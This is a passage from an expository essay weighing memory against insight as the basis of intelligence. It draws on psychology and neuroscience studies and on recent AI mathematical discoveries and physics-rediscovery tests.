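Reading the fortress story also narrowed the range of solutions students thought of. Those who had read it suggested 1.17 other solutions on average, compared with 2.12 for those who had read nothing. Only 2 per cent of those who had read the story thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 per cent of those who hadn't. Sometimes an analogy led people to a bad answer. Of the 24 students who suggested that the general send his groups down one road in succession, ten also suggested spreading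 the rays over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour.

The unused memories are evidence against a simple version of the memory view, but they give the insight view limited support. The hint was only that one of the stories might be useful. It contained no new concept and no clue about what armies have in common with rays, yet almost everybody who received it solved the problem. These students were already capable of seeing the analogy but had no reason to look for it until they got the hint.

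The 1983 follow-up suggests how people might notice an analogy on their own. Gick and Holyoak asked students to compare two stories that used the same principle in different settings. Students who described the shared principle well were much more likely to solve the tumour problem without a hint. Abler students may have done better at both tasks. But if describing the principle helped, then forming an abstract concept is part of what makes a memory easy to find, and the two views describe parts of the same process.

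### Looking for insight in the brain

If insight is a special process, it might look different in the brain. In *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (2004), Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues showed people three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for one word that goes with all of them (here, "apple"). After each solution, people said whether it had come with an "aha!". A little more than half did, so the researchers could compare solutions with and without insight to the same kind of problem.

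Jung-Beeman and colleagues scanned the brains of 13 people and found that part of the right temporal lobe, near the ear, was more active when people solved problems with insight than without it. They had predicted this because the area seems to help people connect distantly related words. They then recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 other people. About 0.3 seconds before people pressed a button to say they had the answer, a burst of fast "gamma" activity began over the same area, but only when they had solved the problem with insight.

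Other researchers have had mixed results. *Deconstructing Insight*, a 2008 study with similar word problems, also found a gamma effect, but further back in the brain. *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports that passing a weak current through that area had no significant effect on verbal insight. But *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper from 2026, cites an experiment in which gamma-frequency stimulation of the right temporal lobe did increase it.

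Even if the finding is correct, we may learn little from it about how people find the answer. Jung-Beeman and colleagues think the burst marks the moment when the solution becomes conscious, and that the brain may have been working towards it for some time. Also, everyone in the experiment already knew the word "apple" and the phrase "crab apple". They needed to retrieve a distant association, which the memory view explains quite easily.

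Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, tried to observe a change of representation directly. They scanned 31 people's brains while they looked at 120 black-and-white pictures that look like meaningless blotches until you suddenly see an object, such as a dog or a doorknob. People rated how sudden, pleasant and certain each answer was, and the researchers added the ratings to measure insight.

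Becker and colleagues compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after each picture appeared with the pattern when the person pressed the button. In two of the six visual areas they examined, the pattern changed more when people reported a stronger insight. They also used two artificial neural networks, one trained on images and one on text, to calculate how similar the hidden objects were to each other. With stronger insight, activity in the same two areas came to match these similarities more closely. This suggests that the brain had begun to represent the object instead of the blotches.

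People also had about twice the odds of remembering an object five days later if they had identified it with strong rather than weak insight. The researchers confirmed this effect on memory, though not the brain results, in a further experiment whose plan they had registered in advance.

This is good evidence that a change of representation is a real event in the brain as well as a feeling. But seeing a dog in some blotches is also a clear case of pattern recognition, since the viewer matches an unfamiliar picture to a concept they already had. Becker and colleagues' results therefore support Ohlsson's theory more than the strong insight view, because they suggest that representations can change without the person forming a new concept.

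### How often are insights right?

People tend to trust an answer that comes with an "aha!", and on small puzzles they're usually right to. In 2016 Carola Salvi and others reported that, on word problems like the one about apples, 94 per cent of insight answers were correct, compared with 78 per cent of answers worked out step by step. One likely reason is that people working step by step can guess when time is running out, whereas people waiting for an insight usually have no answer until it arrives.

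Becker and colleagues also found that stronger insights were more often correct, though their measure of insight included how certain people felt, which makes the link less surprising. But false insights were common, and 40.5 per cent of wrong identifications came with strong insight.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that the feeling of insight may itself make people certain. In a later test, Laukkonen and others scrambled one word in a factual claim, as in "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". People who had an "aha!" when they unscrambled the word were more likely to believe the claim, whether or not it was true. Solving an anagram provides no evidence about chemistry, so participants seem to have mistaken the pleasure of solving it for a sign that the claim was right.

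In the account where he described the omnibus, Poincaré also warned that the feeling of certainty often deceives us, and that we find out only when we try to write down the proof. He had noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed, when he was half asleep.

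## Are people with better memories more intelligent?

If intelligence is mainly memory and pattern recognition, people who remember more should usually be more intelligent. Results from working memory tests fit this prediction well. The evidence on long-term memory is much more mixed, since some people with exceptional memories are otherwise ordinary, and some people with severe amnesia have normal intelligence scores.

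### Working memory and reasoning

In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) tested more than 2,000 US Air Force recruits in four studies. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes one of their working-memory tasks. You see the letters H, N and C and are told to add 4, so you move each letter four places along the alphabet and answer L, R, G. The adding is easy, but you have to remember the first answers while you work out the rest.

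Kyllonen and Christal estimated the correlation between working-memory capacity and reasoning ability at 0.80 to 0.90, where 1 means that each perfectly predicts the other. But reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge than working memory was, and less closely related to mental speed. One of the working-memory tests required people to shift letters along the alphabet, which is a bit like a reasoning test, so it may have raised the correlation.

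*Working Memory and Intelligence* (Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, 2005) combined results from 86 groups of people and found a much weaker correlation between working memory and general intelligence. Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Two teams of critics, led by Michael Kane and Klaus Oberauer, replied in the same journal with higher estimates of the correlation. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people in one ability that you can predict from the other.

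| Estimate | Correlation | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Kyllonen and Christal | 0.80–0.90 | 64–81% |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 0.48 | 23% |
| Kane's team | 0.72 | 52% |
| Oberauer's team | 0.85 | 72% |

Oberauer's team got their figure by reanalysing the data that Ackerman and colleagues had collected. The numbers differ so much largely because the two teams got from test scores to abilities in different ways. A score on the letter task depends partly on working memory, but also on how well you know the alphabet and on luck. So psychologists often give people several tests of each ability and use what the scores have in common to estimate a latent factor, the underlying ability that the tests share. For two single tests,

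correlation between the tests = a × b × correlation between the factors

where *a* and *b* are each test's correlation with its own factor. If both are 0.6 and the factors correlate at 0.85, the two tests will correlate at only 0.31. Real results look like this. In studies from 2002 and 2004, single working-memory tasks correlated at 0.24 and 0.32 with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern.

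Ackerman and colleagues had corrected for random error, but that doesn't remove the effect of knowing the alphabet. The critics were therefore probably right that the link between the abilities is stronger than 0.48. But latent factors can also mislead, because their correlation will rise if the memory and reasoning tests all reward people who cope well with time pressure. Beier and Ackerman replied in *Working Memory and Intelligence Different Constructs* that the two abilities are still distinct, and even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the differences unexplained.

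### Storage or attention?

The psychologist Randall Engle thinks people with good working memories reason well because they can keep something in mind despite interference and distraction, not because they can store more. Engle and colleagues (1999) reached this conclusion in *Working memory, short-term memory, and general fluid intelligence* by comparing simple tests of storage, such as repeating a list of words, with tests in which people have to remember words while also checking sums. After they removed the variation in scores that the two kinds of test shared, scores on the tests with sums still predicted fluid intelligence, but scores on the simple tests didn't.

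Other experiments support this. In 2001 Andrew Conway and others had people repeat a message played into one ear while a voice in the other ear spoke their name. Of those with poor working memories, 65 per cent noticed their name, compared with 20 per cent of those with good ones. The task required little memory, so the people with good working memories seem to have been better at ignoring the other voice. Nash Unsworth and Engle found in 2005 that working memory predicted success on easy Raven's problems about as well as on hard ones. If storage explained the link, working memory should have predicted success better on the hard problems, which have more rules to keep track of.

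Attention, too, is only part of the explanation. In 2008 Jacqueline Mogle and others tested 383 people and found that working memory no longer predicted fluid intelligence once they accounted for how well people retrieved recently learned material from long-term memory. Unsworth and others later found that attention, storage and retrieval each contributed. Oberauer thinks the important ability is making temporary links between items, such as a letter and its position.

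The insight view is compatible with nearly all of these findings, since ignoring the obvious answer and linking items in new ways would both help with restructuring. None of the letters in Kyllonen and Christal's task resembles a stored case. The importance of retrieval is more favorable to the memory view, as is the link between reasoning and general knowledge, although people who reason well may know more because they learn faster.

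### People with extraordinary memories

Jill Price, a woman from California, could say what she had done on almost any day since 1980. When the neuroscientist James McGaugh and his colleagues tested her, she struggled with some tests of abstraction and organisation. She couldn't say what they were wearing when they had her close her eyes. She also told them that she had been bad at memorising things for school.

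Researchers call her ability highly superior autobiographical memory. In 2012 Aurora LePort, McGaugh and others tested 11 people who had it and found that they did about as well as anyone else on most standard memory tests. The next year Lawrence Patihis and others found that people with the ability were as likely as others to form false memories, such as remembering a word that wasn't on a list.

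These cases refute the idea that any extra memory makes a person more intelligent. But a defender of the memory view can reasonably reply that Price remembered the wrong things. A chess master remembers patterns that recur and suggest good moves, while people rarely need to recall everyday details such as what they ate for lunch on a particular day decades ago.

In *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria described Solomon Shereshevsky, a Moscow newspaper reporter who could repeat long lists of words or numbers, sometimes many years after hearing them. He turned every word into a picture, so abstract passages confused him. He also had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing. He once memorised a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6, and so on, without noticing the pattern.

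Most people would remember that table by its rule, because they couldn't memorise all the numbers. Shereshevsky could memorise them, so he didn't need to look for a rule. This suggests that a very good memory might discourage somebody from forming concepts, but he was only one man, and his habit of thinking in pictures may have been the reason he didn't look for one.

Those pictures could also help Shereshevsky. In one puzzle, two volumes stand in order on a shelf, and a bookworm eats from the first page of volume one to the last page of volume two. Shereshevsky pictured the shelf and saw at once that the worm goes through only two covers, because those two pages are on the sides of the books that touch. Most people assume that it eats through both books.

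Memory champions usually rely on technique. In 2003 Eleanor Maguire and others compared ten outstanding memorisers with ten ordinary people and found that the memorisers were not exceptionally intelligent. Nine of them imagined placing the things they wanted to remember along a familiar route. The memorisers were much better than the ordinary people at remembering numbers but no better at remembering pictures of snowflakes.

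The mathematician John von Neumann could supposedly recite the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* until his listener asked him to stop, but Einstein complained of a poor memory for words and texts. The physicist Eugene Wigner, who knew both men, thought von Neumann had the quicker mind but Einstein had the deeper understanding. These stories are good illustrations but provide almost no evidence, since nobody measured either man's memory and we hear about von Neumann's recitations only because he was a genius.

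### What amnesia leaves intact

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, which helps people form memories. Afterwards Molaison could hardly remember anything new for more than a few minutes. Yet he scored 112 on an intelligence test, compared with 104 before the operation.

Molaison had lost the ability to form most new memories, but he still had the vocabulary and general knowledge he had acquired before the operation, so his case doesn't show that people can be intelligent without long-term memory. People can acquire knowledge even after hippocampal damage early in life. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and others described three young people who couldn't reliably remember what had happened during the day but had learned to read and write and attended ordinary schools.

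People with semantic dementia are a better test because they gradually lose their knowledge of what words mean and what objects are. Early in the disease, many of them still do well on puzzles like Raven's matrices. Some reasoning therefore survives the loss of much stored knowledge, which is hard to explain on the strong memory view. But people who lose knowledge as basic as what a kettle is for will struggle with many other problems.

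Amnesia can also damage abilities that intelligence tests don't measure. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) asked five men with hippocampal damage to imagine ten everyday scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach. The patients' average verbal IQ was 103, compared with 104 for ten healthy men. But the patients' scenes scored only 27.5 out of 60 for richness, while the healthy men's scored 45.1. The patients described their scenes as fragmented, more like separate images than a whole.

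A lack of memories to build a scene from may not explain the patients' difficulty, because one patient did no better when the researchers gave him photographs, sounds and smells to use as material. Another patient, also severely amnesic, imagined the scenes normally, possibly because part of his hippocampus still worked. The study had only five patients, and the main scorer knew which participants were patients. Still, the results suggest that the hippocampus helps people join pieces into a coherent scene, whether they are remembering or imagining it.

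This supports the idea that discovery involves recombining memories. Later studies used tasks closer to problem solving. Melissa Duff and others found in 2013 that people with hippocampal amnesia did badly on tests of creative thinking. In 2016 David Warren, Jake Kurczek and Duff found that such people were also worse at puzzles where the solver must find one word that goes with three others, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce". If insight does depend on memory, intelligence tests are a poor way to find out how much, since these patients can score normally on them.

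### Ayumu's memory for numbers

Comparisons between species might seem easier to interpret, because the differences in intelligence are larger. In a study published in 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee called Ayumu five numerals scattered across a touch screen. After 210 milliseconds, white squares covered the numerals, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. He got about 79 per cent of the trials right, and none of the nine people who tried the task came close.

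However, Ayumu had practised a great deal, and the people hadn't practised at all. Two people matched him after Silberberg and Kearns gave them practice (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, 2009). Cook and Wilson complained that journalists and scientists were still repeating the original claim (*In Practice, Chimp Memory Study Flawed*, 2010). They also trained two people, who scored 93 and 97 per cent on the task, according to *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013).

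Matsuzawa said of the practice studies, "Really, I cannot believe this" (Connecticut Public, 2014). In *Primate Memory*, published in Inference, he maintains that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, even after practice. His critics are probably right about five numerals, because two people are enough to show that humans can do it, but Ayumu may still be better than humans with nine.

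Matsuzawa suggested that our ancestors gave up this kind of memory in exchange for abilities such as language, according to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. If so, a sharp memory for what you have just seen would be a poor guide to intelligence. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) mentions that chimpanzees were worse than people at several other tasks, including imitation.

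Researchers also disagree about the general size of a chimpanzee's working memory. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put it at one to three items, against a traditional estimate of five to nine for people. Read first derived his figure from nut-cracking, in which a chimpanzee has to coordinate a nut, a stone to put it on and another stone to hit it with. But *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, in The Conversation, reports higher figures from a test in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

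### Did human intelligence come from a larger capacity?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information they can store and pass between parts of the mind. They reject the idea that evolution gave humans a special ability, such as grammar or reasoning about other people's minds, which then made all the others possible. Their argument has three parts:

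1. Other animals have some success at nearly every task that supposedly requires a uniquely human ability.
2. Humans do better even at very simple learning and memory tasks.
3. A modest increase in capacity can make a completely new kind of thinking possible.

For the first part, they cite a bonobo who learned to understand spoken English. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so he had some grasp of word order. But he had trouble with requests like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which required him to keep more things in mind.

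Chimpanzees needed an average of 2,208 attempts to learn to pick the odd one out of three objects with 90 per cent accuracy, and monkeys needed 3,508, while children aged three to five needed only 203. Humans also took about 30 attempts to learn to tell certain sequences apart, compared with 400 for macaques.

The third part matters most to this debate because it explains how a bigger memory could produce new concepts. Someone who can hold only three letters will see AB or ABA, but can't see that AB repeats in ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to compare every short sequence with the shortest rule that would generate it. For sequences of fewer than about four or five items, the rule was generally no shorter than the sequence, so even a perfect learner could do no better than memorise it. For some longer sequences, the rule was shorter than the sequence, and the learner could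 use it to predict what came next.

They support this with a theorem from computer science. A computer with more memory relative to the size of its input can solve problems that a computer with less memory can't solve, however long it runs. Many other changes to a computer's design only make it faster.

This is a good argument that some concepts require a minimum amount of memory, but it doesn't show that memory is enough. Even a learner with a tiny memory could find the pattern in ABAB by counting which letter follows which, given a long enough sequence. So a small capacity limits what someone can learn at a glance more than what they can learn eventually.

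The learning times are ambiguous too. A child may quickly learn to pick the odd object because she already has the concept of difference. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves report that chimpanzees became better at comparing relationships after learning tokens for "same" and "different", though the tokens can't have enlarged their brains. Cantlon and Piantadosi's explanation is that a symbol packs a complicated idea into less space, which leaves more capacity for the rest of the problem. This is chunking, and on this account concepts improve memory as much as memory helps people acquire concepts.

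Archaeological evidence is another reason to doubt that capacity is sufficient. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* compares marks made by hunter-gatherers in Europe with the earliest forerunner of cuneiform writing, and finds that the marks could encode roughly as much information. If so, people had the capacity for something like writing more than 30,000 years before anyone wrote.

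Cantlon and Piantadosi also say explicitly that they are not explaining why some people are more intelligent than others.

### Memories without context

The neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga thinks that humans differ from other animals in how they store memories, rather than in how many they can store. He has recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains. In 2005 he and his colleagues reported that one neuron responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to photographs of other people. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name.

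Researchers have found that animals store similar memories in separate groups of neurons, which helps keep the memories distinct. Medical Xpress' *Human intelligence just got less mysterious, neuroscientist says* (2020) describes Quian Quiroga's claim that this doesn't happen in the human hippocampus. He says the same neurons represent a friend whether you met her at work or on a beach, so the memory leaves out the details of the setting. He thinks this explains why humans are so good at abstract thinking.

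Other neuroscientists dispute this. In 2021, Nanthia Suthana and others published a reply defending the evidence that the human hippocampus keeps similar memories apart. After all, people can usually remember where they parked today without confusing it with yesterday's spot. Quian Quiroga also argues that the number of neurons can't explain the difference because chimpanzees have a comparable number. But by common estimates, humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, more than twice as many as chimpanzees, so Cantlon and Piantadosi's explanation is still possible.

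If Quian Quiroga is right, the memory view and the insight view are much harder to separate. A person who stores an event without its setting has already begun to form a concept, and can later recognise the same thing in another setting. But people don't always store things so abstractly. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students, for example, needed a hint before they could use the fortress story.

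## What do AI systems with vast memories show about the question?

Developers train large language models on far more text than any person could read, so the models look like a good test of the memory view. In 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised most of what people have written hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. Swanson had used a library to connect fish oil with Raynaud's disease in much this way.

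Amodei guessed that the models weren't yet skilled enough at putting facts together. An economist at Marginal Revolution had quipped in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them", but was less sure by the time of the post *Dwarkesh’s Question*, which reported that Patel had heard no good answers. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that people also miss most of the connections between things they know. The writer Gwern Branwen noted in 2025 that a model does nothing between questions, whereas people's minds wander. Gwern suggested a program that keeps picking two remembered ideas and looking for a link, while a second program throws out the dull links. A million ideas would give the first program about 500 billion pairs to check.

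On most of these accounts, the models, like Gick and Holyoak's students before the hint, had the relevant memories but no cue to connect them.

### From old proofs to new ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found papers that already contained the solutions. His site listed the problems as open because he didn't know of any solutions.

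Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had got from an AI model. Within hours somebody noticed that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977. But in January 2026 the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another problem, and nobody could find an earlier solution. The same month a team led by Google DeepMind reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones.

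Barreto and Price found that the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their questions to make the problems sound easier. The wording added no mathematics, but it affected whether the model used the mathematics it already knew.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid of 100 points gives 180 such pairs, and some cleverer arrangements do slightly better. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed number ε above zero, however small, no large arrangement could reach

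n^(1 + ε) pairs

The model found arrangements that do. According to MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that ε can be greater than 0.014.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. The conjecture states that finding a choice that satisfies even 1 per cent is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists.

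In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the hypothesis in terms of chance. If each whole number *x* had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, you would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis implies that such differences never grow much faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

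AI systems have now made major discoveries, at least in mathematics. It is harder to tell whether they did so by forming new concepts or by using what was already in their training data.

### How original are the proofs?

The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the Erdős result a real conceptual advance. Mullainathan said the model didn't use brute force and introduced some small new abstractions. But he thought it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and he didn't compare the result to Einstein's leaps.

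Other mathematicians put more weight on persistence. Most experts believed Erdős was right, so few had looked for a counterexample. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians can. MAA's article also attributes the success to hypothesizing that Erdős was wrong and doing a lot of work with known methods, but adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity.

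If Einstein showed insight by applying Riemann's geometry, a known method, to an unexpected problem, it seems fair to say that a machine shows insight when it does something similar. The unit distance result looks like a recombination of known ideas with a few new ones added, but that also reasonably describes much human mathematics.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate for a new concept. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof on the night of its release. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", in first reactions that her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

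A code here is a way of writing out a message at great length so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Researchers had mostly tried to prove the conjecture with two kinds, the Hadamard code and the long code, and had got stuck with both. The Hadamard code lists the answer to every question of the form "is the number of ones in these positions odd or even?" The long code lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. For a ten-bit message, the Hadamard code has 1,024 bits, while the number of bits in the long code has 309 digits.

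Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying the proof with other experts. By the end of October she was describing the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract, reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). (A noise test checks whether answers stay the same after small random changes.) The new code is therefore closely related to the Hadamard code. It is still new, since experts had known the Hadamard code for decades without finding this version, but it is less unfamiliar than it first looked. Planck's energy elements similarly seemed less original once historians had read Boltzmann.

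People had also been getting close. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread in September. This resembles the simultaneous discoveries that Merton collected, although it doesn't show that the three would have found the same code.

Some of OpenAI's other results depend less on new ideas. In October, before the full Riemann hypothesis was proved, OpenAI proved a weaker version. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) suggests that this earlier proof contains little that is original. The proof's own write-up describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Aaronson says that a new algorithm for multiplying tables of numbers, from the same release, takes a completely different approach from earlier ones.

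Nobody yet knows how original the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. It consists of 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas. It may contain a new concept that students will one day learn, or it may be a very long combination of known methods.

### Why not in 2023?

A simple lack of memory doesn't answer Patel's question, because by 2023 models already held far more mathematics in memory than any mathematician. The biggest change since then has been in how they use that material. From 2024, companies used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to work through problems at length. They also increased the amount of input a model can process at once. The original GPT-4 could handle about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas many later models can handle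 hundreds of thousands.

In the terms psychologists use for people, the models gained working memory and learned to search. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, which they estimate at between one and twenty million tokens. Price, who doesn't have the training to check proofs, used a simpler version of this. He gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to look for mistakes, and repeated the process until a solution seemed to work.

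This is evidence against the strong memory view, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the models also got bigger and learned more facts. It fits Simon's broader theory of recognition plus search fairly well, and it also fits Amodei's guess that the models lacked skill rather than knowledge. Search still often fails. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, so the model's knowledge and three hours of work were usually not enough.

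### Could a model discover relativity?

Mathematical discoveries don't show whether a model could have made Einstein's discoveries in physics. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had led the 2007 study of imagination in people with amnesia and now heads Google DeepMind, suggested testing this by training a model only on what people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it discovered general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

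This test is easier than it sounds because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity, the equivalence principle and an argument that gravity bends light. The model would still have to find curved spacetime and the equations of general relativity, but the memory view already explains those steps fairly well. A model trained only on text up to early 1905 would have to change what "time" means, which is a harder step.

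David Benrimoh and others proposed more detailed rules in 2026 for what they call the Einstein Test:

1. A committee secretly chooses a past breakthrough and collects what people knew before it.
2. The AI system learns from this collection and receives the problems that scientists faced at the time, worded so as not to give away the answer.
3. It can ask for experiments. Experts supply the results if scientists of the time had them or could have got them.
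4. The experts check whether its theory is equivalent to the historical one or better.

They left open how many breakthroughs a system must rediscover and how long it can take. The second step will be especially hard to word well, because choosing the puzzle was often a large part of the discovery. For example, a prompt that put the magnet and the wire next to Lorentz's local time would already contain much of Einstein's insight.

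An independent researcher, Michael Hla, tried something similar on a small scale. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and told it about phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. At one point, 张 reports, it suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of the light quantum. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about an accelerating lift, a large hint, since Einstein had to come up with that himself. The model mostly failed, though, and often just imitated the style of old books.

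We can learn very little from this failure, because there was no reason to expect relativity from a model far smaller than one that struggled with school maths. Hla's sister model, trained on text up to 1905, has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 40 billion tokens, according to mhla's *GPT-1905*. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly 400 times as much calculation to train. Even much bigger models from that period were poor at reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, reports that in 2022 a Google model with 540 billion parameters solved only 17.9 per cent of a set of school maths problems. It solved 56.9 per cent when researchers showed it examples with the steps written out.

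Hla's later model also learned only from English, while most of the physics that Einstein read was in German. It can take in just 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words. A modern model of the same size would be a fairer comparison. If that model couldn't explain relativity even after training on relativity textbooks, we could learn nothing about discovery from the failure of Hla's model.

Talkie is a larger model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing talkie* that it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. But it also has some later knowledge. Old documents can carry the wrong date, and 张 reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Talkie's developers also used modern Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After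 this kind of training, a smaller version started writing listicles.

Success is as hard to interpret as failure, because a single misdated textbook in the training data could teach a model relativity. Talkie's developers have also shown such models a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, to see whether they could write new ones. That seems a more useful test for small models, because it measures whether they can learn something unfamiliar without having to match Einstein.

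### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Researchers can avoid leaks by simulating the data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and others trained a model on simulated planets that followed Newton's laws, and it became very good at predicting where each planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's formula is

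force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the two objects, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The formulas they recovered were wrong, and they differed from one set of planetary systems to another.

This is the clearest example of a system that learned a pattern but not the concept behind it. But it doesn't rule out that such networks can find laws, because Vafa and his colleagues trained theirs only to predict positions, which it could do without Newton's formula.

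In 2026 Ziming Liu and others got better results by changing how a network of the same general type learned. When they represented positions as continuous numbers and added noise during training, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newton's forces. With a long record of the orbit, the network could extend the curve, but with only a short one it had to use the force on the planet. So in this case a shorter memory led to the more general law. But the researchers already knew that Newton's law depends only on the present state, so they had done part of the work of discovery themselves, as BACON's programmers had.

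Large language models can also do experiments, which the orbit model could not. ARIA, a British research agency, gave them simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules quite unlike those on Earth, and let them use invented instruments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the worlds based on physics, ecology and genetics, neither found more than three. These scores are generous, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and didn't penalise wrong rules. Still, the models found some rules they couldn't have memorised, and newer models did much better than those from six months earlier.

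### Can a model know too much?

Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, thinks that memorised knowledge holds models back. He told Patel in October 2025 that they rely on it too much and are bad at going beyond what is on the internet. He argued that people are poor at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns. He would like to remove most of a model's factual knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can think and look up facts when needed.

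Shereshevsky, who memorised a table of numbers without noticing its obvious pattern, is a good human example of memory without insight. A 2026 study by Zhang provides some evidence from AI models. Zhang described imaginary worlds to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in everyday language. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object moves only while something is pushing it. The models had to work out the rules, state them precisely and use them to make predictions. They passed 6 of 15 trials in that world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated world.

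In the complicated world, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. People in the water-jug experiment similarly kept using a method that had worked before. When asked to review their own work, the models reported no mistake in at least two thirds of the trials that contained one.

But a large store of facts also helps with discovery. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* by changing what models learned. They focused on "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that her next sighting will be of a new species. Similarly, a high rate of monofacts suggests that many true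 statements are missing from the training data.

Leaving out a term for sampling error, they proved that under certain assumptions

probability of a discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error)

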